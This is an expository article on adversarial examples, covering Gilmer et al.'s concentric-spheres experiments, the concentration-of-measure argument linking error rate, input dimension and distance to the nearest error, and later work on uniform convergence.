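# Adversarial examples, input dimension and classifier error: Gilmer et al. (2018) and its implications

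## Adversarial examples and high-dimensional geometry: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The best-known cases are images. An attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then labels it "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect and named it. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated it independently in the same year, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

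Adversarial examples were surprising because networks' errors were rare yet very close to every image tested. One network that Szegedy and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits got only 1.54% of its test images wrong. Yet for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could find a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. For the digit reader, the necessary change averaged about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger random noise (standard deviation 0.1) caused no errors on the same network's training images. Even noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits left about half of the labels correct. So the errors lie very near each image, but in directions that random noise almost never takes.

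In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) proposed that this situation arises because inputs have many dimensions and classifiers make a few errors. They proved this for an artificial task, telling two concentric spheres apart, where any classifier with a small constant error rate has an error close to almost every point that it gets right. The proof gives an upper limit on robustness at a given error rate. It leaves open whether a classifier could eliminate its errors and whether the result extends to photographs.

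### Classifiers, distances and attacks

A classifier takes a list of n numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, and n is called the input dimension. The digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Each image is a point in n-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions, one for each label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The test error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels in a set not used for training.

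Calling an image "slightly changed" requires a measure of distance, and two are common. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), describes both. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single pixel, however many pixels change. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit is a change of 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while turning one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in both. The two norms rank these changes in opposite orders, and neither matches human vision very well. The choice matters because Gilmer and colleagues' theorem concerns Euclidean distance, while much of the work on defences uses the maximum norm.

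An attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in the simplest possible way. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, adding a fixed amount ε to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and after each one returns to the nearest point of the allowed set:

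x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, L is the loss for the correct label y, and Π projects back onto the allowed set, for instance all images within 0.3 of the original in the maximum norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, which is why they think no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence, but not proof. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so a distance found with PGD is only an upper estimate, and the true nearest error may be closer.

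At each step, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the altered images. The goal is to minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss reachable within the allowed set. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a set size. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8% clean and 89.3% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, they reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The wider of their two CIFAR-10 networks reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with lower clean accuracy.

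### The error set

Gilmer and colleagues state the puzzle with one set and two numbers. The error set E contains all the inputs that a given classifier labels wrongly. The error rate is the probability that an input x, drawn at random from the data distribution, falls in that set:

μ(E) = P[x ∈ E]

The average distance to the nearest error is the mean Euclidean distance from such an input to the closest point of E:

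d(E) = E[d(x, E)]

(The E outside the square brackets denotes an average.) The test error estimates μ(E), but only coarsely when errors are rare. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 could easily make no errors on 10,000 test images. Papers on defences report d(E) less often than the share of inputs that have an error within some fixed distance ε. The two measures are closely related. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the distances from inputs to their nearest errors clustered tightly around their mean, so d(E) was roughly the ε at which half of the inputs had an error within that distance.

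The puzzle is that μ(E) and d(E) are both small. For the digit reader above, μ(E) is about 0.015. A change of 0.065 per pixel is a Euclidean distance of 0.065 × √784, or about 1.8, while two images can be as much as 28 apart.

In two dimensions, errors that are rare but close to most inputs must be scattered, but in high dimensions they need not be. If lakes cover 1% of a country and everybody lives near one, there must be many small lakes, because a single big one would leave most people far from the water. The early explanations of adversarial examples started from something like this two-dimensional picture.

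### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The error set depends on the true label of the *changed* input, but much of the literature defines adversarial examples without using that label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions into three types, each of which compares the classifier's label for the changed input with a different label. Under the error-region definition, the changed input is adversarial if the classifier's label differs from the changed input's true label. Under the prediction-change definition, the classifier's label must differ from the one it gave the original input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier's label must differ from the original input's true label.

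If an attacker alters an image of a 3 that the classifier labels correctly, a person would usually still see a 3. But the attacker might add enough ink to close the loops, so that the image really is an 8.

| What the altered image shows | Classifier's label | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Now an 8 | 8 | no | yes | yes |
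| Now an 8 | 3 | yes | no | no |

A perfect classifier can produce only the middle row. Its error set is empty, so it has no adversarial examples of the error-region kind, and Diochnos and colleagues assign it infinite robustness. It can still have many of the other two kinds wherever a small change to the input changes the correct label.

The definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and invisible changes, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, treat the three definitions as almost equivalent in practice. In theory they can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" exactly when every bit on some list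 equals 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, and the learned rule lists those 5 and 45 unnecessary ones. On random strings of bits, the learned rule errs about 3% of the time. Changing its answer takes about 25 bit flips on average, which makes it look very robust. Making it wrong takes only two or three, because the attacker just has to set the 5 relevant bits to 1. The right answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still answers "no".

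Gilmer and colleagues' argument uses the error region. Their theorem assumes a classifier that errs on some fraction of the sphere, and it does not apply when that fraction is zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the 2018 result as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, which is a mistake if "optimal" means free of errors.

### Explanations before 2018

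Szegedy and colleagues proposed the most extreme version of the scattered-lakes picture, suggesting that adversarial inputs might be like the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Adversarial inputs might similarly form tiny "pockets" that a random test never hits, although they lie next to every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objected that nobody had explained why training should produce such a peculiar function. The evidence was also against the idea. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the direction of the gradient's sign, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels. Pockets at very exact locations also wouldn't explain why networks with different designs so often fail on the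 same altered image.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of its n input values by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. The size of the shift in the maximum norm is ε, however large n is. With ε = 0.25, this attack raised the error of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train, and the same one-step attack works on them.

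So explanations of adversarial examples already involved dimension by 2014. In the linear account, many tiny changes to the input add up inside one particular kind of classifier. The 2018 account relies instead on the geometry of the data in high dimensions, and it doesn't depend on the form of the classifier.

Tanay and Griffin doubted that dimension mattered at all. They pointed out that the score also grows with n, so the push stays the same size relative to it. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, trained a linear classifier at each size, and got an error rate of 2.7% both times. The changes needed to fool the classifiers looked equally conspicuous at both sizes. This is reasonable evidence against the linear argument but weaker evidence against dimension in general, since pixels made by interpolation mostly repeat their neighbours. They suggested instead that the data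 fill only a thin sheet within the space of all images, and that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it runs close alongside that sheet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave further evidence against the linear account, finding that networks were less linear along the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions.

The thin sheet, or data manifold, is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Another popular view was that adversarial examples lie off this manifold, in regions where the network had no training examples and there is no reason to expect it to behave sensibly. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) gave some evidence for this in *PixelDefend*. Models that estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution assigned low probability to most adversarial images, whatever the attack. Their defence moved each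 incoming image back towards the training distribution before passing it to the classifier.

Other researchers looked for a fault in the architecture or the training. Some suspected that the layers amplified small differences. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated an upper bound on this amplification for each of the eight layers of AlexNet, a well-known image network, and the product of the eight bounds is nearly 800,000. They warned that a high bound does not show that such amplification occurs. The proposed cures included penalties on the weights, different non-linear functions, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Many defences from this period failed when other researchers made serious attempts to break them.

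Gilmer and colleagues observed that nearly everyone assumed adversarial examples came from some flaw in the model or its training, which a better design would remove. Researchers had not generally agreed on one explanation by 2018, and in 2020 Machado and colleagues found that they still had not.

### Concentration of measure

The alternative rests on a fact about high-dimensional spaces that is independent of neural networks. Every point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is at distance 1 from the centre, so the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1. If the point is chosen at random, all its coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. Each coordinate averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√n, which is about 0.045 when n = 500.

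Bradford (2021), in *Some limiting distributions of random variables arising from high-dimensional processes*, gives the density of one coordinate x as proportional to (1 − x²)^((n − 3)/2), which is very nearly a normal curve for large n. In three dimensions the exponent is zero and the density is flat, so equally thick horizontal slices of a globe have equal surface area, whether they lie at the equator or at a pole. At n = 500 the exponent is 248.5, and the density at x = 0.3 is less than a ten-billionth of the density at x = 0.

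The equator is the set of points where this coordinate is zero. On an ordinary globe, the band within a height of 0.1 of the equator contains 10% of the surface. That share rises to about 68% at n = 100 and 97.5% at n = 500. At n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, about 3 points in 100 million lie outside the band.

Any direction can serve as the pole, so the same holds for every equator. Whichever equator we fix first, nearly all points lie close to it, even though each point is the pole of some equator and lies as far from that one as possible.

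In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that is not very small. Mathematicians call this general phenomenon concentration of measure. Vitali Milman put it forward in the early 1970s, building on an idea of Paul Lévy, according to the American Mathematical Society's description of a book on the subject. Mathematicians usually quantify it as the largest fraction of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set that fills at least half of the space. On the sphere at n = 500, with ε = 0.1, this fraction is about 1.3%.

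Error sets are much smaller than half the sphere, but they can still be close to most points. Suppose a classifier's errors make up 1% of the sphere and fill the region around the north pole. On a globe, that region is a small disc that starts at height 0.98, far from nearly all other points. At n = 500, it starts at height 0.104, just above the equator, where almost all the other points are. The errors are then close to almost every point without being scattered across the sphere. Arranging them in some other shape would not keep them farther away. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size grow least when everything nearby is added to them.

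## What neural networks do on the concentric spheres

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, or calculate the true label of an arbitrary grid of pixels. Gilmer and colleagues therefore chose an artificial task in which both are known exactly. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. To make an input, they drew n independent numbers from a normal distribution, rescaled the resulting vector to length 1, and multiplied it by 1.3 with probability one half. This spreads the points evenly over each sphere.

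The correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre. A short program can classify every point correctly by adding up the squares of its n coordinates and checking whether the total is 1 or 1.69. The sphere of radius 1.15, halfway between the two spheres, separates the classes with the widest possible margin. Researchers can also easily change n while leaving everything else alone, which is hard to do with photographs. Gilmer and colleagues call the outer radius of 1.3 somewhat arbitrary and did not explore others in detail.

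*Adversarial Spheres* first appeared as a preprint in January 2018 and also appeared at a workshop at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. In September 2018 the authors renamed it *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* and changed some of the numbers.

### Errors that random testing missed

The main experiment used n = 500 and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training took a million steps with 50 new points at each, or 50 million in all. Gilmer and colleagues then tested the network on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. A true error rate above 2 in 10 million would very probably have produced at least one error.

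They found errors anyway, by searching for them. Their manifold attack is PGD confined to the sphere:

x_(t+1) = r · (x_t + η·g) / ‖x_t + η·g‖

Here g is the gradient of the network's probability for the wrong class, η is the step size, and r is the radius of the sphere on which the search began. A step may leave the sphere, but the division returns the point to it, so the true label never changes and each resulting point is exactly as probable under the data distribution as the starting point. A defence that detects improbable inputs, like the one Song and colleagues built for images, would not flag these points.

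Running the attack until it converges finds the worst errors, where the network is most confident of the wrong label. Stopping it at the first wrong label gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error, which averaged 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 (√2) apart. Even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, about seven times the average estimated distance to an error.

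A random step of the same length almost never reaches an error. If we start at a random point on the inner sphere and move 0.18 along the sphere in a random direction, we arrive at another uniformly random point, so the chance that the network gets it wrong is its ordinary error rate. The digit reader showed the same pattern.

Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space give some idea of the error set's shape. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was almost exactly the ideal circle of radius 1.15. When one of the directions pointed at a worst-case error, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points to the inner sphere even though they were at more than twice its radius. In a slice through two worst-case errors, the network mislabelled the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. The network could do this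 and still make no errors in 20 million tests because a circle is a vanishingly small part of a 499-dimensional surface, and a random point practically never lands near any particular one.

Gilmer and colleagues also searched the space between the spheres. The nearest point there that the network assigned to the outer sphere was, on average, 0.0796 away from an inner-sphere point, at a radius of 1.07. The task gives no label to points at that radius, so whether this is an error depends on a convention. If the correct boundary is midway between the spheres, the network's classification changes at about half the proper distance. The errors on the sphere are roughly twice as far away, but they are errors without any such convention. They are also a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold.

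These results depend on the dimension. With n = 2 and only 100 training points, the same design made no errors on a dense grid of test points covering both circles. In the retitled version, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors below n = 100, and at n = 100 the nearest errors were about 0.7 away. Under the earlier title, they had put the highest error-free dimension at around 60. Neither threshold is exact, because a search can miss errors. The fall in the distance to the nearest error, from about 0.7 at n = 100 to 0.18 at n = 500, is more informative.

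*Distance Learner* (2022) introduced networks that estimate how far a point lies from each class's data manifold, and used the concentric spheres as one of its test cases. The experiments again found adversarial examples but no errors on ordinary test points.

### How small is a distance of 0.18?

The spheres have no equivalent of a change too small to see, so 0.18 can only be called small relative to other distances. It is small compared with the distance between random points, but not compared with the 0.3 gap between the classes. Even a perfect classifier with its boundary midway between the spheres would change its answer if an inner-sphere point moved straight outwards by 0.15.

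So if we counted any change of answer as adversarial, the perfect classifier would look slightly less robust than the faulty network does against attacks confined to the sphere. The network's change of answer at 0.18 counts as a failure because the point is still on the inner sphere, at a distance of exactly 1 from the centre.

The experiment is therefore better compared with image changes that plainly preserve the class than with changes that nobody can notice. Even this comparison is imperfect. At n = 500, a step of 0.18 along the sphere changes the input values by about 0.008 each, while a typical value is about 0.045. A change of nearly a fifth would be quite visible in most pictures. The experiment shows that a very accurate network can have errors near almost every input, and that these errors can lie on the data manifold, but it can't show how near they should be in a photograph. *From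 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory that still teaches the spheres argument, treats it as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

The task can also be learned from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) proposed a method based on the distances between training points and argued that it classifies the spheres almost perfectly with a modest amount of data, even under attack. In high dimensions, a random inner-sphere point is about 1.41 from nearly all other inner-sphere points, while a random outer-sphere point is about 1.64 from nearly all inner-sphere points. Moving a point by 0.1 changes each distance by at most 0.1, so the two cases can still be distinguished. High dimension therefore helps this method, although it also makes the ReLU network's errors hard to find by sampling.

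### A network whose errors can be calculated

The boundary of a ReLU network with a thousand units in each layer is too complicated to write down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also studied what they called the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, each unit squares its input, and the output is the sum of these squares multiplied by one learned number, plus another. After a suitable rotation of the input, which changes nothing about the spheres, the output is proportional to

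α_1·z_1² + α_2·z_2² + … + α_n·z_n² − 1

where z is the rotated input and the α_i depend on the learned weights. The network answers "outer" when this is positive and "inner" when it is negative. Its boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and the coefficients α_i set how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction.

This makes it possible to tell whether the network makes any errors without searching for them. The inner-sphere point along direction i has z_i² = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its score is α_i − 1, and the network misclassifies it if α_i is above 1. The corresponding outer-sphere point has z_i² = 1.69, and the network misclassifies it if α_i is below 1/1.69, or about 0.592. The score of any other point is a weighted average of the scores of these points on the same sphere, so the network is perfect exactly when all n coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

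With 1,000 hidden units, n = 500 and a fresh batch of points at every step, training produced a perfect network. All 500 coefficients were in range, so there were no errors for an attack to find. High dimension therefore does not make errors unavoidable.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of a million points, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but this time most of the coefficients were wrong. In the text of the retitled version, they report that 325 of the 500 were out of range and that the estimated error rate was near 10^−20. The figure caption has 394 and 10^−11, as does the text of the earlier version, so the caption probably describes an older run. On either count, at least 65% of the directions contain errors that no feasible amount of random testing would reveal.

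To test whether training had simply stopped before the network reached a perfect solution, Gilmer et al. started it at one, with all the coefficients in range. At that point, the network gave inner-sphere points a probability of 0.0016 of being "outer", and outer-sphere points 0.9994. Further training lowered the average loss on test data, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, more and more coefficients left the range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss even when the network already labels all of them correctly, while the rare points where the network is becoming worse barely affect the loss.

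### Why wrong coefficients give right answers

Each z_i² of a random inner-sphere point averages 1/n, so the sum of the α_i·z_i² is close to the plain average of the coefficients. This average must be right, but individual coefficients can be too high or too low as long as the errors balance out. An attack succeeds by moving the point towards directions where the coefficients are too high.

The central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normal, turns this into an estimate of the error rate. A uniformly random point on the inner sphere can be written as u/‖u‖, where u is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. The network gets the point wrong if

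Σ α_i·u_i² / ‖u‖² > 1

Multiplying both sides by ‖u‖², which is the sum of the u_i², and rearranging gives

X = Σ (α_i − 1)·u_i² > 0

The lengths have disappeared, and X is a sum of independent terms. Each u_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. So X has mean μ = Σ(α_i − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(α_i − 1)². If X is roughly normal, then

error rate on the inner sphere ≈ P[X > 0] ≈ Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. For an accurate network μ is a large negative number of standard deviations, which makes the error rate tiny. (The proposition in the paper's main text has a sign slip in the last step and omits the square root in σ. The derivation in the appendix has the correct variance.) The outer sphere works the same way, with 1.69·α_i in place of α_i and the inequality reversed.

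Suppose that the coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean 0.796, the middle of the allowed range, and standard deviation 0.3. About half of them are then out of range. The average of α_i − 1 is −0.204, and the average of its square is 0.204² + 0.3², or about 0.132. With n = 500, μ is −102 and σ is about 11.5, so μ/σ is −8.9. The estimated error rate is 3 × 10^−19. Since μ grows in proportion to n and σ only to √n, the same spread of coefficients has very different effects in different dimensions:

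| Input dimension n | Share of directions wrong | Estimated error rate, inner sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | half | 10% |
| 50 | half | 0.25% |
| 100 | half | 0.0035% |
| 200 | half | about 1 in 100 million |
| 500 | half | 3 × 10^−19 |

This classifier would pass every random test anyone could run at n = 500, although its coefficients are no better than at n = 10, where anyone would notice that it is bad.

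The distance to an error, however, hardly changes. Multiplying each z_i of a typical inner-sphere point by 1 + 1.31·(α_i − 0.796) and rescaling the result to length 1 shifts weight towards the directions with high coefficients, just enough to bring the score up to the boundary. The point moves by about 0.37, and the calculation does not involve n. Raising the dimension has made errors more than 10^17 times rarer without moving them away from typical points.

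The normal approximation is least reliable far out in the tails, where all the smallest error estimates come from. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this. They looked for a rigorous upper bound instead, but the bounds they found were too weak to be useful. They could confirm that the estimate matched the measured error rate only when errors were common enough to count, so a figure like 10^−20 is best read as "far too rare to observe".

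Gilmer et al. also considered classifiers that leave out part of the input. One adds up the squares of only the first k input values and compares the total with a threshold. In the retitled version, the example at n = 2,000 leaves out 62% of the input, so k = 760. The sum then averages 0.38 on the inner sphere, with a standard deviation of about 0.015, and 0.64 on the outer sphere, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. A threshold near 0.48 is more than six standard deviations from both averages, and the central-limit formula gives an error rate of about 2 × 10^−10. The paper gives 10^−14, which fits n = 3,000 better, or a model at n = 2,000 that leaves out about half of the input. The classifier would look perfect in tests at either error rate.

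Such a classifier is also easy to fool. If an inner-sphere point is zero in all 1,240 values that the classifier ignores, the squares of the 760 values it uses add up to 1, and it labels the point "outer". If an outer-sphere point is zero in all 760 values that the classifier uses, their squares add up to 0, and it labels the point "inner".

Training can lead to the same situation. A quadratic network needs at least as many hidden units as input values to be perfect, since otherwise some directions have a coefficient of zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with 1,000 units at n = 2,000, half the number required. Its estimated error rates were 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer one. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a network may have to be much larger to make no errors than to make very few. This follows from arithmetic for the quadratic network, but they didn't establish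 it for networks in general. If it does hold generally, it would explain why ordinary test accuracy is such a poor guide to whether a network is big enough to be robust.

Gilmer and colleagues compared error rates with distances to the nearest error and found that both the quadratic network and the ReLU network came close to the same theoretical limit. They take this as evidence that what they learned from the quadratic network also applies to the ReLU network, which is more complex and whose boundary is not an ellipsoid.

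### Training points moved to the other sphere

A year later, the spheres became a test case for a different question, namely why large networks work on new data at all. A network with far more parameters than training examples can memorise completely random labels. Fitting the training set therefore guarantees nothing by itself, yet in practice such networks also do well on new inputs. The usual way to explain this was to prove an upper bound on the gap between test error and training error. Most of these proofs rely on uniform convergence, which requires the gap to be small for all the classifiers in some set at once:

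P[ for every h in H: |test error of h − error of h on S| ≤ ε_unif ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here S is a random training set, H is the set of classifiers, and δ is the small probability allowed for unlucky training sets. Researchers had tried to get better bounds by removing from H the classifiers that training never produces.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that no choice of H will always be small enough. One of their examples used spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points,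 even when there were about 60,000 of them.

These errors are like the case where an attacker turns a 3 into an 8 and the classifier still labels it a 3. The correct label changes but the network's output does not, so the moved points are adversarial examples only under the error-region definition.

The moved points are a problem for uniform convergence because of the symmetry of the spheres. Moving a uniformly random point from one sphere to the other gives a uniformly random point on the other sphere, and both classes are equally common, so the moved set S′ is just as likely to be drawn as a training set as S was. A bound may disregard a fraction δ of all training sets, but it has to disregard the same ones for every classifier, and these can't include the S′ of almost every S. The bound must therefore cover a case in which a classifier has a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on S′. This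 means the bound can't be much lower than 1, which makes it uninformative because an error rate is never above 1. This remains true even if H contains only classifiers that training produces and that all have a low test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed the misclassification in the sphere experiment but did not prove that it had to happen. They did prove it for a linear classifier, where the mechanism is easier to follow. Each input has a few useful values and a very large number of random ones. After one step of training on m examples, the useful part of the classifier contributes 4 towards the correct label of every input. The random part contributes about 32 on each training example, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the random part contributes almost zero because the noise doesn't match any of the copies, so the useful part is enough to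 give the right answer. But if we reverse the sign of a training example's noise, the contributions are 4 and −32, and the answer is wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks are similar, with a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many microscopic distortions around the training data.

On their research group's blog, Locus Lab (2019), they repeated the sphere experiment with n = 500, radii of 1 and 1.2, and training sets of 1,024 to 8,192 points, and got the same result. They also rejected the suggestion that a few unusually difficult examples cause the distortions, since a sphere is the same in every direction and so has no such examples.

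They point out a loophole in their argument. It depends on counting the gap in both directions, and the troublesome classifier does better in the test than on S′. The argument therefore does not rule out a bound that limits only how much worse a classifier can do in the test. As far as they know, though, every existing method of proof gives a two-sided bound or follows from one. They also leave open whether uniform convergence would work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

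Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, found a much more local cause. They studied infinitely wide ReLU networks, for which training with squared error has an exact formula, and set all the biases (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums) to zero except the one at the output. Without that last bias, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so moving a point from one sphere to the other can't change the output's sign. The network must therefore give a training point and its moved copy the same answer, and since it is right about the training point, it is wrong about the copy.

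With an output bias, there is a second term:

f(x′) = (r′/r)·f(x) + β²·(1 − r′/r)·γ

Here x′ is the moved copy of x, r and r′ are their distances from the centre, and β is the typical size of the output bias at the start of training. The quantity γ depends on the training set but not on x. Training makes f(x) equal to +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one. For radii of 1 and 1.11, the network classifies the copies of outer-sphere points correctly when β²γ exceeds 9.1, and the copies of inner-sphere points when it exceeds 10.1. Because γ is the same for every point, all copies from the same sphere switch between wrong and right at the same threshold. Accuracy on the moved set can therefore only be zero, the outer sphere's share of the points, or 100%. In experiments with n = 100, it jumped between these values where the formula predicted.

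More training data raises β²γ, towards a limit of about 19 for these radii, so the effect disappears once the training set is large enough. Bachmann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra data, which is to start training with a larger output bias. In their tests, this removed the effect completely and improved accuracy on new points. It also worked in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also tried isolating a "clean" part of the network, as Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested. That part classified the test data perfectly, but with small training sets it still failed on moved points unless the bias was large enough.

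Results in Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), fit this account. The effect weakened with very large training sets and vanished when the outer sphere had a radius of 2. By Bachmann and colleagues' formula, the higher of the two thresholds is r_2/(r_2 − r_1), where r_1 and r_2 are the inner and outer radii. This threshold is 11 for the radii in the 2019 experiment and 2 when the outer radius is 2.

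Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from this dataset rather than a deeper problem with neural networks. The label depends only on the radius, while ReLU networks with a small output bias respond mainly to direction. This explanation is convincing for the spheres, but Nagarajan and Kolter's proof for the linear example still holds because that example involves no radius, so uniform convergence can still fail for other reasons. A larger bias also doesn't address the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found. Those errors lie on the *same* sphere as the starting point, and Gilmer and colleagues trained their first network on a stream of 50 million fresh points, so it had no fixed training set to memorise.

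## The theorem linking error rate, dimension and distance to the nearest error

The limit that both networks came close to follows from a theorem about the sphere, and it applies to any classifier, whether or not it is a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues state it for the inner sphere, as Theorem 5.1. Let E be the set of inner-sphere points that a classifier gets wrong, and let p be its accuracy there, so that μ(E) = 1 − p. Then

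d(E) = O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used to estimate the quadratic network's error rate. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 0.99. The O means "at most a constant times", with the same constant for every classifier and every dimension. So the average distance to the nearest error is at most a modest number that depends only on the error rate, divided by the square root of the input dimension. On the outer sphere, all distances are 1.3 times as long.

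### Why a single cap is the best arrangement

The formula includes the size of the error set but not its shape, which looks wrong at first because shape affects the distance to the nearest error. A reader commenting on *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a 2018 LessWrong post, pictured the errors as red polka dots on a white sheet. Every white point is close to a dot if there are many tiny ones, but not if a few big ones cover the same area.

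The reader was right that shape matters, and it matters on the sphere too. The theorem gives the distance for the most favourable shape, and on a high-dimensional sphere even that distance is short. (The reader did add that the sheet might be a misleading picture of high-dimensional space.)

The most favourable shape is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere that a flat plane cuts off. For any set A, let A_ε be A together with every point of the sphere within distance ε of it. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere is that if B is a cap of the same size as A, then

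μ(A_ε) ≥ μ(B_ε) for every ε > 0

Among sets of equal size, a cap therefore grows least when we add every point within a fixed distance of it, so it leaves the most points farther away. Gilmer and colleagues take this result from Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman's *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies* (1977), which used it to study how close to round the cross-sections of a convex body can be. They credit the first general proof to a 1948 paper by E. Schmidt, while *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) traces the version it uses to Paul Lévy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a counterpart for normally distributed points, in which half-spaces replace caps.

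In their own proof, Figiel and colleagues gradually rearrange A into a cap. They pick two opposite points as poles and a meridian joining them, then slice the sphere at right angles to the axis. Each slice is a sphere with one dimension fewer. In each slice, they replace the part of A with a cap of the same size centred on the meridian. This keeps the total size of the set the same and, if the theorem already holds for the slices, does not enlarge the set's neighbourhoods. The proof can therefore go up one dimension at a time from a trivial case.

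If the set is not yet a cap, finitely many such steps with different meridians will fit it inside a smaller ball. Figiel and colleagues show that, among all sets with the same size as A and neighbourhoods no larger than A's, one has the smallest radius. That set must be a cap, because otherwise finitely many more steps would reduce its radius.

To get from neighbourhoods to average distances, we can use the fact that the average of any non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds ε:

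d(E) = ∫ (1 − μ(E_ε)) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

A cap has the smallest μ(E_ε) at every ε, so it has the largest integral. Figiel and colleagues measure the distance between two points as an angle θ, while Gilmer and colleagues use the straight-line distance, 2·sin(θ/2). The straight-line distance increases with the angle, so the same sets are optimal for both distances.

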